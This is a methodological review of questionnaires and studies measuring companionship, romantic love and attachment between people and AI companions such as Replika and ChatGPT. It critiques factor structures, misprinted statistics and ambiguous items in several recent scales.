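Companionship differs from support in that it includes time people spend together when neither needs anything. In a 2025 review, Jaime Banks and Z. Li found that researchers who wrote about companionship with machines often left it undefined, or described the machine instead of the relationship. Some, for example, defined a companion as an app that offers emotional support, though a user of such an app may not see it as one. Other studies used stand-ins for companionship such as love, loyalty, addiction or how human the machine seemed.

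Banks and Li proposed a definition with five parts, or facets. Banks (2025), in *Measuring Machine Companionship*, turned it into a questionnaire. The five facets are:

- dyadism: the connection is between two parties
- autotelicity: the user values it for its own sake
- coordination: both parties build it through joint effort
- temporality: it unfolds over time
- positivity: the user experiences it as good

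Banks and a second scholar wrote 54 items and cut them to 44 with the help of comments from four expert reviewers. Each item completes a sentence that begins "My connection with [companion's name]", and users rate their agreement from 1 to 7. Banks removed all items with reversed wording, reasoning that feeling alone is not the opposite of being together. That is a fair point, but without reversed items, someone who tends to agree with everything will get a high companionship score.

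The first sample consisted of 467 adults, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States, who said they used AI for social purposes. They also had to paste in two conversations with their companion. Although Banks ran two extra rounds of recruitment to find users of companion apps, 74.9% of the sample named a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as their companion. Only 19.7% named a dedicated app, and 5.4% named an AI built into a social media platform.

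Exploratory factor analysis did not reproduce the five facets. After Banks dropped items that loaded below .60 on their main factor or above .40 on another, 12 items remained on two factors.

| Factor | Items | Examples | Average | Omega |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eudaimonic Exchange | 7 | "makes me better", "is inspiring", "is collaborative" | 5.32 | .93 |
| Connective Coordination | 5 | "involves mutual care", "is a strong bond", "means focusing on one another" | 4.25 | .92 |

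The final scale retains no temporality items and only one item for autotelicity, the quality that comes first in Banks and Li's definition. That item, "is meaningful in my life", does not clearly measure whether people value the connection for its own sake, since they may find it meaningful because it is useful.

Banks then tested the two-factor structure on 249 new users. The fit was acceptable but not good, with a CFI of .942 (just below the usual .95 cutoff) and an RMSEA of .098 (just under the .10 cutoff for poor fit). A one-factor model fit much worse, even though the two factors are strongly correlated. The paper reports an RMSEA of 1.015 for the one-factor model, which is probably a misprint, since the reported chi-square figures imply about .17.

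### What the two factors predicted

Banks compared the two scores with other measures that should be related to companionship. Each analysis included both scores, so each standardised coefficient below shows how one score is related to the outcome among users with the same score on the other. A dash means the link was not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Eudaimonic Exchange | Connective Coordination | In the second sample |
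|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian motives | .78 | −.16 | Similar |
| Belief that the AI can plan and act | .46 | .24 | No link with Coordination |
| Belief that the AI can feel | – | .66 | Similar |
| Overlap between self and AI | .21 | .51 | Similar |
| Pleasant feelings towards the AI | .48 | – | Similar |
| Relatedness (feeling close and cared for) | – | .52 | Linked with both |
| Loneliness | −.17 | – | No link with either |

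The first row, the most surprising result, concerns users' ratings of how far qualities such as "useful" and "productive" motivated them to talk to their companion. Banks expected people who valued the relationship for its own sake to care less about these qualities, but scores on Eudaimonic Exchange, which measures valuing it that way, rose steeply with these utilitarian motives.

The Eudaimonic Exchange factor may partly measure satisfaction with a helpful tool. Three quarters of the sample named a general-purpose model, and someone who prepares for exams with ChatGPT could sincerely agree that the connection "makes me better", "is collaborative" and "is a purposeful exchange". In the first sample, scores on this factor were higher among users of general-purpose models (5.44) than among users of companion apps (4.93), but this difference did not appear in the second sample.

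Connective Coordination looks more like companionship in the everyday sense. Scores averaged 4.90 among people who called the AI a friend, partner, spouse or sibling, and 3.18 among those who called it something like an assistant or collaborator. Scores did not differ between companion apps and general-purpose models, so the role users give an AI seems to matter more than the product type.

Its negative link with utilitarian motives is easy to misread. The two factors correlate at .70, so we can work out the ordinary correlation between Connective Coordination and utilitarian motives:

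−.16 + (.70 × .78) = .39

Overall, users who felt a stronger bond were more utilitarian. The relationship was slightly negative only among users with equal scores on Eudaimonic Exchange.

This matters for the two patterns, or "templates", that Banks drew from the data. Canonical correlation, the method used, finds the weighted mix of the two companionship scores that correlates most strongly with a weighted mix of the other measures. It then finds a second pair of mixes uncorrelated with the first.

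In the pattern Banks calls socioinstrumental, users score high on both dimensions of companionship, have strong utilitarian motives, and feel strongly that the AI provides companionship. In the autotelic pattern, Connective Coordination is high relative to Eudaimonic Exchange. These users see the AI as able to feel and as part of themselves, their need for relatedness is met, and usefulness motivates them less.

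The evidence for low Eudaimonic Exchange in the autotelic pattern is weak. Its correlation with the pattern was −.232 in the first sample. Researchers usually ignore correlations weaker than .30, but Banks lowered the cutoff to .232 to include it.

However, the patterns may have replicated better than the paper suggests. Banks reports that the figures for the autotelic pattern changed from −.232 and .528 to −1.207 and 1.350 in the second sample. Correlations can't exceed 1, so the later figures must be a different statistic, probably the weights. The weights in the first sample were −1.195 and 1.368, almost the same as those later figures.

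In the first sample, people with higher Eudaimonic Exchange scores were slightly less lonely, but the two factors together explained only 1.6% of the variance in loneliness. In the second sample, neither factor was related to loneliness. A sample of 249 would miss a link this weak more often than not, so Banks's conclusion that companionship and loneliness are not linked is too strong.

The length of the relationship was unrelated to companionship scores, but this result is also doubtful. One companion was recorded as 533 months (44 years) old, which can't be right for a chatbot of this kind. This entry accounts for more than half of the variance in companions' ages and could easily have hidden a real correlation.

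### Five profiles of users

The socioinstrumental and autotelic patterns describe how scores vary together, not groups of people, so one user can show both to some degree. To look for groups, Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, applied latent profile analysis to the original 467 users. This method assumes that a sample contains several hidden groups, each with its own typical scores, and estimates which group each person probably belongs to.

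Sahandi and Banks settled on five profiles using the two companionship scores, utilitarian motives, the belief that the AI can feel, and the overlap between self and AI. The table gives averages on scales from 1 to 7 for four of these measures and two well-being outcomes.

| Profile | Share of users | Eudaimonic Exchange | Connective Coordination | Utilitarian motives | Belief that AI can feel | Relatedness | Loneliness |
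|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 6.95 | 6.69 | 6.95 | 3.94 | 6.00 | 2.63 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 6.19 | 5.46 | 6.23 | 3.36 | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 4.90 | 4.28 | 5.21 | 3.43 | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 4.76 | 2.87 | 5.40 | 1.69 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 3.28 | 1.57 | 4.56 | 1.13 | 2.67 | 4.05 |

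None of the profiles fits the autotelic pattern of a strong bond with low utilitarian motives. The users with the strongest bonds also had the strongest utilitarian motives. The neutral-utilitarian group comes closest, but its Connective Coordination is only average and its utilitarian motives are only slightly below average, so its members can hardly be said to value companionship purely for its own sake.

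Sahandi and Banks settled on five profiles partly by judgement. A standard measure of fit favoured six, but adding the sixth only split existing groups. The profiles rank in nearly the same order on every measure. We would see much the same result if users varied along one continuous scale of closeness and the method had divided that scale into groups. Sahandi and Banks also interpret the profiles as points on a continuum.

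Even the intimate-bonded users, a group of only about 30 people, did not on average agree that their AI could feel. They scored 3.94, just below the midpoint of 4. Strong companionship therefore doesn't seem to require a firm belief that the companion has feelings, though this average could also come from a mix of users who are convinced and users who reject the idea.

The profiles explained 34% of the differences in relatedness. Some of this comes from overlap between the questions, since people who say that their connection "involves mutual care" and "is a strong bond" have already reported much of what a relatedness score measures. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the AI meets a need that would otherwise go unmet.

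The figure for loneliness was only 4%, and just three of the ten comparisons between profiles were statistically significant. The intimate-bonded users were the least lonely, but a one-time survey can't show whether their companions helped or whether less lonely people form such bonds more easily. The result also isn't new evidence for the link between companionship and lower loneliness, because Sahandi and Banks reused the sample in which Banks had found that link and left out the 249 people among whom it had disappeared.

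## Romance and the styles of love

Deri and colleagues define romance as sexual interest or a wish to be long-term partners. A user who writes erotic scenes with a chatbot and soon forgets them could therefore get the same high romance score as one who considers himself married to a chatbot and never discusses sex with it. Psychologists who study love between people make finer distinctions, and researchers have applied two of their theories to AI.

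### Sternberg's triangle

In 1986 the psychologist Robert Sternberg proposed that love has three components. Intimacy is a feeling of closeness and connection. Passion covers physical attraction, sexual feelings and excitement. Commitment is the decision to love someone and to maintain that love over time. The kind of love depends on which components are present. For example, passion alone is infatuation, and Sternberg called the combination of all three consummate love.

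The Triangular Love Scale for couples has 45 items, 15 each for intimacy, passion and commitment. *The role of sexting in couple wellbeing for Italian women* reports alphas of .93 to .95 for the three scores. A chatbot user could hardly answer the passion item "I especially like physical contact with" the partner, but the commitment item "I cannot imagine ending my relationship with" the partner works for a chatbot unchanged.

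Researchers have also applied the theory to musical instruments, brands and e-wallets, according to *I love you, my AI companion! Do you?* (Ng, Wan and colleagues, 2025). Early studies of love for AI borrowed from the work on brands.

### Love for a partner and love for a product

In *Can People Experience Romantic love for Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), Song, Xu and Zhao surveyed users of intelligent assistants and concluded that users can develop intimacy and passion for the assistants. According to *Understanding Users' Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, these feelings were linked to greater commitment, which was linked to a stronger intention to keep using the assistant. Intention to use is a more natural outcome for a study of products than for a study of love.

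Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Love Toward AI*, criticise this study and two later ones, on voice assistants and ChatGPT, for using measures of brand love. They argue that brand love leaves out the commitment found between partners and mainly reflects how good a product seems, so it usually fades when the product gets worse. They also criticise studies that took a scale for couples and replaced "partner" with "AI", which produced items about exchanging gifts and visiting each other's homes.

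The point about commitment needs qualifying, because Song and colleagues did measure something they called commitment. Ng and colleagues modified their items for AI companions:

| Component | Items | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | Three items on feeling emotionally close to the companion | .95 |
| Passion | The companion is "very attractive", "captivates me" and "really fascinates me"; "I am enthusiastic about my AI companion" | .90 |
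| Commitment | "I am very focused on my AI companion"; it "would be my first choice"; the user would rather spend time with it than with anyone else | .87 |

The commitment items cover how much users prefer the companion now, but not whether they intend to stay with it, which is central to Sternberg's definition. The passion items don't mention sex or physical desire, and someone could agree with all four about a new video game. This may be because the paper first defines passion in terms of physical attraction and sexual feelings, but later as a strong inclination towards an activity that people like.

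Ng and colleagues' study is still one of the few to apply the triangular theory of love to people who use companion apps. They surveyed 527 people in October 2024, more than half of whom used their app over ten times a day. But participants didn't have to be in a romance, and the screening question listed Reddit, a discussion site, as an example of a companion app. The study therefore shows that app users can answer triangular items consistently, but not that high scorers are in love.

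The items in Niu and colleagues' video experiment are much closer to romance between people. Participants rated whether they would want a physical relationship with the character and whether they would be willing to marry it legally. The researchers chose the marriage items to find out where people stop treating an AI character as a possible partner.

Average commitment was 3.95 out of 7 for the real person and between 3.31 and 3.56 for the three AI characters, though the gap with the anime character was not statistically significant. But men's passion ratings were higher for the most humanlike AI woman (5.35) than for the real woman (3.91). Looks may explain much of this difference, because the researchers chose human actors of ordinary attractiveness and report no similar limit for the AI characters.

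The evidence that these items measure separate things is weaker than it appears. The paper reports a sample of 134 and an RMSEA of .065, but the reported chi-square gives that RMSEA only if each person's four sets of ratings are treated as coming from four different people. With a sample of 134, the same chi-square gives an RMSEA of about .13, which indicates a poor fit.

A third approach is to look for the triangle in conversations. In *Bonding with AI*, Xu (2025) estimated how much intimacy, passion and commitment 8,631 users expressed in 44,683 interactions with AI companions over three months. All three increased as users interacted more, but by smaller and smaller amounts. They were higher with characters designed as romantic partners than with those designed as service providers. Users who expressed more intimacy in their first interaction were more likely to continue the relationship.

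This last finding is useful because it links a score to what people did later. The difference between types of character is less informative, since romantic role-play calls for loving messages. The data also cover only about five interactions per user, so they mostly describe the beginnings of relationships.

### Lee's six styles

In 1973, the sociologist John Alan Lee described different styles of loving, rather than components of love, and compared them to a colour wheel. Three are primary (Eros, Ludus and Storge), and three others are mixtures of these (Mania, Pragma and Agape). Two people can love their partners equally but in different styles.

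In 1986 Clyde and Susan Hendrick turned Lee's theory into the Love Attitudes Scale, a questionnaire for human relationships. Li and colleagues based their Love Attitudes Scale toward AI on the same theory because it covers possessive, practical and self-sacrificing love, which Sternberg's triangle doesn't treat separately. They also cite research that found Sternberg's components hard to tell apart.

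The researchers wrote 51 new items, had four psychologists review them, and then gave the items to 383 adults on Credamo, a Chinese survey platform. They ran an exploratory factor analysis with the number of factors fixed at six. They dropped items with a main loading below .50 or a loading on a second factor within .30 of the main one. From the rest, they kept the four items with the highest loadings on each factor, for a total of 24.

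| Style | Lee's meaning | Example from the AI scale | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eros | Passionate love | "My AI lover's appearance perfectly matches my aesthetic" | .80 |
| Ludus | Love as a game | "A relationship with my AI lover does not require a long-term commitment" | .88 |
| Storge | Love as friendship | "I enjoy spending quiet time with my AI lover" | .76 |
| Mania | Obsessive love | "I have a strong possessiveness towards my AI lover" | .90 |
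| Pragma | Practical love | "I highly value the problem-solving ability of my AI lover" | .79 |
| Agape | Selfless love | "For my AI lover, I am willing to endure anything" | .87 |

These alphas are good for scores with only four items each. The six factors together accounted for 59.67% of the variation in the answers.

Li and colleagues then tested the six-factor structure on 311 new people from the same platform, and it fitted well (CFI = .957, RMSEA = .050). However, they report no comparison with a model that has fewer factors, so fewer than six might be enough. Storge also failed one of the tests because it overlapped too much with the other factors.

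### What the six scores correlate with

A third sample of 205 people completed the scale and answered questions about triangular love, trust in AI and dependence on it. The researchers expected every style except Ludus to correlate positively with these measures.

| | Eros | Ludus | Storge | Mania | Pragma | Agape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passion | .28 | −.62 | .76 | .42 | .27 | .60 |
| Intimacy | .24 | −.62 | .74 | .32 | .18 | .56 |
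| Commitment | .23 | −.62 | .66 | .40 | .17 | .61 |
| Trust in AI | .24 | −.46 | .66 | .12 | .22 | .58 |
| Emotional dependence | .14 | −.33 | .41 | .34 | .19 | .53 |
| Instrumental dependence | .04 | .11 | .05 | .24 | .22 | .03 |

With 205 people, correlations weaker than about .14 are not statistically significant.

The expectation mostly held, except in the first row. Eros is supposed to be passionate love, yet it correlates with passion at only .28, while Storge, the friendship style, correlates at .76. This is probably because Li and colleagues redefined Eros for AI as an interest in the lover's appearance, and all four of its items are about looks or voice. A high Eros score on this scale therefore means a user cares how the companion looks and sounds, not that they feel passion for it.

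Ludus has the same problem in a milder form. Lee used the term for people who enjoy love as a game, but one of the AI items describes the user as "not genuinely emotionally invested" and another describes them as able to leave at any time because the lover is not human. Someone who thinks love for a machine is absurd would agree with both. Its strong negative correlations with passion, intimacy and commitment are what we would expect if Ludus measures doubt that the relationship is real.

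Agape had the strongest link with emotional dependence (.53), which is plausible because it includes being unable to feel happy unless the AI lover is happy first. Neither Agape nor Storge was related to instrumental dependence, so love and reliance on AI for practical tasks seem largely separate. The correlation of .66 between Storge and trust is harder to interpret, because one Storge item calls the AI lover the user's "most trusted" confidant.

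Li and colleagues conclude from the average scores that people mainly want practical, passionate and companionable relationships with AI. In the third sample, Storge averaged 5.78 out of 7, Pragma 5.44, Eros 5.32, Mania 4.79, Agape 3.49 and Ludus 3.07. But these averages also depend on how demanding the items are. People will agree to share details of their day with an AI much more readily than to endure anything for it, so the low Agape score doesn't show that they find selfless love less appealing than friendship.

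Men scored significantly higher than women on Agape (3.87 compared with 3.28). The paper also highlights higher Ludus scores among women and higher Storge scores among men, but neither difference was statistically significant.

### Real and imagined lovers

In the second sample, 112 people had experience with an AI lover and 199 did not. The table compares the two groups' scores. The gaps are in standard deviations, estimated roughly from the paper's test statistics.

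| Style | Who scored higher | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ludus | People without experience | 0.9 |
| Storge | People with experience | 0.8 |
| Agape | People with experience | 0.7 |
| Eros | People with experience | 0.3 |
| Mania | People without experience | 0.3 |
| Pragma | No significant difference | 0.1 |

The first three gaps are large. Those for Eros (p = .015) and Mania (p = .028) are less certain, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for six comparisons.

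Li and colleagues treat these differences as evidence of validity because the scale distinguishes the two groups. This is a lenient test, as they didn't predict which group would score higher on each style. The result for Mania is especially awkward. They expected Mania to rise with willingness to have an AI lover, and in the third sample it did, though weakly (.16). But in the second sample, people who had had an AI lover scored lower on Mania than those who hadn't.

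There are at least two possible explanations. Three of the four Mania items are about the AI having similar relationships with other people or responding to them. People who would hate to share a lover may never start a relationship with a chatbot that talks to millions of others, and those who do may get used to sharing it. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and Li and colleagues leave the cause open.

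The scale's main weakness is that most participants answered about an imagined relationship. Only 341 of the 899 participants across the three samples (38%) reported a current or past romance with an AI, and the instructions asked the rest to imagine one.

Li and colleagues point out that the Hendricks' scale also allows imagined answers. But adults who have never been in love have usually watched friends, relatives and fictional characters go through it. Few people have seen an AI romance up close, so those who imagine one may mostly be giving their opinion of such relationships. If believers agree with the warm items and sceptics with the Ludus items, factor analysis will find factors in those opinions even if the same factors don't exist among people with AI lovers.

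The researchers could have checked this by testing the six factors separately among the 341 people with experience, a large enough group, but they report no such analysis. Until someone does one, the scale is better supported as a measure of attitudes towards AI romance than of love for a particular companion.

The 38% figure is also a poor guide to how common AI romance is. The participants were mostly young adults who chose to take a paid online survey, and the question counted anyone who had ever regarded an AI as a lover. In the Elon survey, only 9% of American companion users had used AI for romantic chat.

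### Accounts from people in AI romances

Studies of people in romantic relationships with AI companions are smaller and mainly descriptive. Djufril and colleagues (2025) asked 29 Replika users who had chosen the app's romantic partner setting a series of open-ended questions. The participants were 20 men and 9 women aged 16 to 72, according to Sex and Psychology. Many described love, and some had acted out weddings and pregnancies with their companion. The Debrief's *She Was and Is Pregnant with My Babies* takes its title from a 66-year-old man who called his Replika his wife.

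In early 2023, Replika's developers temporarily removed erotic role-play, which created an unplanned test of what holds these relationships together. Users who loved Replika only as they might love a brand should have become less attached when the product got worse. Almost all the study participants reported that the change harmed their well-being and their connection with the companion. One man compared it to hearing someone he loved say "let's just be friends".

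Some users became more committed despite the restriction on sexual role-play. One man switched to less graphic talk and "came out loving my Replika even more". Another changed the relationship setting to married and acted out a wedding and a honeymoon while the restriction was still in place. These relationships survived both the loss of sexual role-play and a worse product, which supports Li and colleagues' argument that brand love is the wrong model.

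The sample probably overrepresents loyal users, because Djufril and colleagues recruited from Replika communities on Facebook and Reddit, and users who left the app over the change were less likely to still be in those communities.

Users could stay loyal partly because they didn't blame the companion. Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* reports that many users believed a filter was rewriting their Replika's messages against its will. They saw the companion as separate from the company, so they could be angry with the company while staying devoted to their Replika.

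Some people who use general assistants also separate the companion from the product. In *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with AI companions and analysed 43 survey responses and over 41,000 posts and comments from a Reddit forum about AI boyfriends. When an update changed a companion's behaviour, some people gave it new instructions or tried to recreate it on another company's platform. A brand-love scale would count leaving ChatGPT as a loss of loyalty, even though these users left to keep their partner.

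Five of the 13 interviewees also had a human partner, and four of those partners knew about the AI. One of the married men in Djufril's study wrote that he loved his wife but could love his Replika with an intensity that she "cannot handle". *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) cites earlier work in which some people had one AI partner and others had several. Commitment to an AI companion therefore doesn't have to be exclusive. The Mania items in Li's scale measure whether users mind sharing the AI with other people, but not whether users themselves have other partners.

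These romances can also develop and end much as human ones do. The interviewees in *`My Dataset of Love'* (2025) went through stages that resembled human dating, from exploration to stability. AlphaGalileo's *Romantic relationships with AI evolve in a similar way to human ones* describes interviews with 17 people, some of whom had been through something like a break-up. These accounts show that it is reasonable to ask such users about love and commitment, but the samples are too small to show how common each pattern is or to test a scale.

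### Whether sex, affection and commitment need separate scores

Most of the numerical evidence seems at first to favour a single score. The table gives the correlations between Sternberg's three components in the three questionnaire studies.

| Study | Who answered | Intimacy and passion | Intimacy and commitment | Passion and commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues | 527 companion app users | .80 | .81 | .87 |
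| Li and colleagues | 205 Chinese adults, with or without an AI lover | .81 | .77 | .77 |
| Niu and colleagues | 134 people rating characters from short videos | .56 | .57 | .65 |

The figures from Ng and colleagues are heterotrait-monotrait ratios, which estimate how strongly two scores would correlate without random error. A similar correction would raise Niu's figures only to about .59, .60 and .69, so the two studies' results do differ. Ng and colleagues accepted ratios up to .90. Under the stricter limit of .85, which Li and colleagues used for their scale, passion and commitment would count as the same construct.

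But none of the passion items used by Ng and colleagues are about sex, and none of their commitment items are about the future. Feeling close to a companion, being fascinated by it and preferring its company would be expected to go together. The correlations are lowest in Niu's study, where participants were asked directly about a physical relationship and marriage. The comparison is only suggestive because those participants were judging strangers, but it is consistent with the idea that more specific items would separate the components better.

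The descriptions give more direct reasons for keeping them apart. The Character.AI study suggested that romantic role-play doesn't require a romantic bond. *Erotic AI Chatbots Offer Research Opportunities for the Behavioral Sciences* (Pearson and Curtis, 2025) quotes a Character.AI user who set out to have a sexual role-play and ended up with "a very touching platonic story". When Pearson and Curtis wrote in January 2025, they knew of no formal research on sexual chat with AI.

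Affection is not specific to romance. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) found that users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. A high closeness score doesn't show that a bond is romantic, because most people would also give a high score to a sister or a parent.

Commitment is the easiest of the three to misread from chat events. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* notes that AI companions may propose marriage or simulate pregnancy themselves, and some interviewees in *`My Dataset of Love'* were astonished by such behaviour. A questionnaire item on whether a proposal has taken place would count the chatbot's proposal as the user's commitment. The romantic intimacy factor in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) combines such milestones with sexual conversation and feelings of sweetness, so two users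 could reach the same score in very different ways.

*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) concludes from studies based on Sternberg's theory that users genuinely experience passion, intimacy and commitment. The interviews support this for some people, but the questionnaires don't yet show passion or commitment as Sternberg defined them. To show these, researchers would need to ask people in actual AI romances whether they sexually desire the companion and whether they intend to stay if the companion changes. How often they engage in sexual role-play is a matter of behaviour, so it should have a separate item. Another item should ask whether they write as themselves or as a fictional character.

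## Attachment: comfort, closeness and separation

People can rely on someone for comfort without being in love with them, as young children do with their parents. Psychologists call this bond "attachment". John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth developed attachment theory to explain how infants behave with their caregivers, and in 1987 Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver applied it to love between adults.

### What an attachment figure does

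An attachment figure is someone a person turns to for comfort and security. Four signs mark such a relationship, and a toddler visiting a strange house with her father might show all of them within an hour:

- Proximity seeking: she stays close to him and keeps checking where he is.
- Safe haven: when a dog barks, she runs to him for comfort.
- Secure base: knowing that he is there, she goes off to explore the other rooms.
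- Separation distress: she cries when he leaves without her.

Harvard D3 describes an article in which the researcher Julian De Freitas applies the same four signs to AI companions. A user might open the app every evening, turn to the companion after an argument, feel braver about a job interview because the companion will be there afterwards, and grieve when an update changes its personality.

Attachment is also a bond with a particular individual. A stranger who is just as good with children won't console a toddler who has lost her father. Similarly, a user who is attached to a chatbot should mind if an equally capable one replaces it, unlike a user who only wants help with spreadsheets.

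Adults differ in how they handle these relationships, and psychologists usually describe the differences along two dimensions. People high in attachment anxiety worry about being abandoned and watch closely for signs of it. People high in attachment avoidance dislike closeness and keep their distance. People low on both are called secure.

"Attachment" in the title of a study about AI can refer to a user's attachment style with other people or to a bond with the AI. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026), in *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, surveyed 277 active users of AI companions to see how attachment style and age shape the intimacy that lonely people form with their companions. That study uses the first meaning. The scales below are meant to measure how users relate to the AI.

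### The Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale

Before building the scale in *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*, Yang and Oshio (2025) checked whether AI serves the functions of an attachment figure. They adapted six questions from a survey about people, two for each of three functions, and asked them of 56 Chinese adults who had used AI. They counted participants as using AI for a function if they included it in their answer to at least one of that function's two questions.

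| Function | Share who included AI, by question | Reported share for the function |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity seeking | Most like to spend time with: 23%; don't like to be away from: 45% | 52% |
| Safe haven | Want to be with when upset: 20%; count on for advice: 75% | 77% |
| Secure base | Would tell first about an achievement: 16%; can always count on: 39% | 75% |

The last figure can't be right. Nine people chose AI for one of the secure-base questions and 22 for the other, so at most 31 of the 56 (55%) could have chosen it for one or both. Also, neither question covers exploration, which a secure base is meant to support.

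The safe-haven figure may be accurate, but it is misleading because it comes almost entirely from the question about advice, which people also seek from search engines. Wanting company when upset is closer to what attachment theory means by a safe haven, and only 11 of the 56 wanted AI's company then. The original survey also asks people to name the person they most want for each purpose, whereas here AI counted if they included it among those they wanted, even if they preferred someone else.

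In a second pilot, 63 people rated 20 statements about their relationship with AI. Yang and Oshio had adapted most of them from scales for human partners and pets, and added some based on participants' own comments, such as a worry about becoming dependent on AI. None of the added statements survived the factor analysis. Seven items remained, which users rate from 1 to 7:

| Dimension | The user... | Alpha in the pilot | Alpha in the main study | Average in the main study |
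|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety toward AI | needs shows of affection from AI to feel accepted; often asks it to express intimacy and commitment; often asks it to show more feeling; often wishes its feelings were as strong as the user's own | .90 | .69 | 2.26 |
| Avoidance toward AI | prefers not to show AI deep feelings; feels uncomfortable opening up to it; prefers not to be too close to it | .67 | .79 | 3.95 |

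The main study tested these items on 242 new people, and the two-factor model fitted very well (CFI = .992, RMSEA = .028). When 108 people completed the scale again a month later, both scores correlated at .69 with their earlier values, so the scores are fairly stable.

The alpha for anxiety is less reassuring. It fell from .90 in the pilot to .69, which for four items means that the average correlation between them dropped from about .69 to .36. Yang and Oshio had picked the items that worked best among the pilot's 63 participants, far fewer than the usual minimum of 200, so some of the pilot's consistency was probably due to chance.

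It is also unclear whether the two dimensions are positively or negatively related. The factor analysis gives a correlation of .29, but the scores correlate at −.17. One of the signs may be a misprint. Only the Chinese version has been through these tests, so a researcher using the English translation would need to repeat them.

Anxiety toward AI was only weakly related to anxiety toward people (.17), and avoidance toward AI was unrelated to avoidance toward people (.00). Someone who keeps friends at a distance may therefore be comfortable opening up to a chatbot. In a press release, which Neuroscience News published as *How Humans Emotionally Bond With AI*, the researchers' university cautions that the findings do not mean people are forming genuine emotional attachments to AI.

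### Why anxiety is not the strength of a bond

Attachment theory doesn't support treating a high anxiety score as a sign of strong attachment. A woman who has been happily married for 40 years may be so attached to her husband that his death would devastate her, yet never worry that he will leave. She would score low on both anxiety and avoidance.

The same is possible with AI. Suppose Ruth talks to a companion every night, tells it everything and sleeps better for it. She doesn't ask it to express affection or expect it to love her back. Karl uses a chatbot to check spreadsheets. He has never wanted affection from it, and he wouldn't mind telling it how he feels if he had a reason to. Both could give all seven items a 1, so they would get identical scores on Yang and Oshio's scale even though only Ruth would miss her chatbot.

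High avoidance scores are ambiguous too. Someone may prefer not to be close to AI because closeness feels threatening, or because being close to a program seems silly. This is less of a problem with scales for human partners, because the people who complete them usually have a partner to think about. Yang and Oshio had argued that measuring attachment to AI makes sense only if AI serves attachment functions, but they didn't limit their main study to people who used it as an attachment figure.

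The results also suggest that anxiety toward AI is different from strength of attachment. People higher in this anxiety had lower self-esteem (−.24) but did not use AI more often (−.03). If the anxiety score measured how much AI mattered to them, we would expect some link with use.

The anxiety items also leave out the fear of abandonment that defines attachment anxiety between people. Yang and Oshio reason that AI can't choose to abandon anyone and is always available. But a company can withdraw or change a companion, and users may fear that. The four items mainly measure a wish for affection, so someone who fears that an update will change their companion could score lower than someone enjoying a romantic role-play.

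Later researchers have blurred the distinction. *Beyond Overlap*, which introduces a measure of how far people include AI in their sense of self, uses the seven items as a single measure of "AI attachment", with an alpha of .82. The alpha is respectable, but a single score can't show whether a user needs reassurance, feels at ease with the AI or has hardly any relationship with it.

### Two scales called the AI Attachment Scale

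Two research teams have each published an "AI Attachment Scale". Both scales have 15 items and three subscales, so they are easy to confuse.

Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2025) describe their attachment scale in *Attachment to artificial intelligence*. They developed it in five studies of 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States. Cheng and Yu (2026) published their scale in *Ergonomics*, with an exploratory factor analysis on 531 people and a confirmatory one on 375.

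| | Kasturiratna and Hartanto | Cheng and Yu |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Emotional closeness | Emotional support |
| Separation | No subscale | Separation distress |
| Exploring with confidence | No subscale | Secure base |
| AI in place of people | Social substitution | No subscale |
| Courtesy towards AI | Normative regard | No subscale |

Two of Cheng and Yu's three subscales take their names from attachment theory, and the third, emotional support, is much like the theory's idea of a safe haven. Kasturiratna and Hartanto's version covers a wider range of social behaviour towards AI but has no separate score for distress at separation, one of the clearest signs of attachment.

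*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), a later study, gave the scale to 290 American adults and reports some of its items. Emotional closeness includes "I look forward to interacting with AI", social substitution includes an item about turning to AI when the user needs someone to talk to, and normative regard includes "I try to treat AI respectfully". The alphas were .90, .95 and .90, respectively.

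The total score is the average of the three subscales, so courtesy makes up a third of it. Suppose one user feels no closeness to AI and never turns to it for company but is always polite to it, and scores 1, 1 and 5. Another finds some comfort and company in AI but sees no reason to be polite to it, and scores 3, 3 and 1. Both users have a total of 2.33 out of 5, although the second is surely more attached.

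The subscales can also have different correlates. According to Kasturiratna and Hartanto's abstract, lonelier people were more likely to turn to AI when they lacked human connections. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (Lakhan, 2026) reports that loneliness was associated with social substitution but not with overall attachment, so a researcher who used only the total score would miss the link. People with stronger overall attachment to AI were more socially anxious but also more satisfied with their lives, so a high score isn't in itself a sign of harm.

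In the American sample, people with stronger attachment reported slightly more critical thinking about AI (.28), such as checking its answers, so a high score also doesn't seem to mean that a user believes whatever the AI tells them. Frequent use may explain part of this link, because people who used AI more often also reported more critical thinking, and Kasturiratna and Hartanto found that people who spent more time on AI tended to be more attached to it. But critical thinking was self-reported too, and people can think they are careful when they aren't.

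In the student project *Assessing Attachment to AI*, Broderick objects that Kasturiratna and Hartanto based their scale on attachment to pets, which is a different kind of relationship because owners care for their pets, while AI users mostly want help. This is a fair reason to examine the items, but not to reject the scale outright. Some users do try to care for their AI companions, and Yang and Oshio also took three of their seven items from a pet scale.

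A more basic problem is that the items quoted from Yang and Oshio's scale and Kasturiratna and Hartanto's refer to "AI" in general. Someone can look forward to using AI and still be happy to switch from ChatGPT to Claude. Attachment is to a particular partner, so the items should name the companion or at least tell users to think of a specific one.

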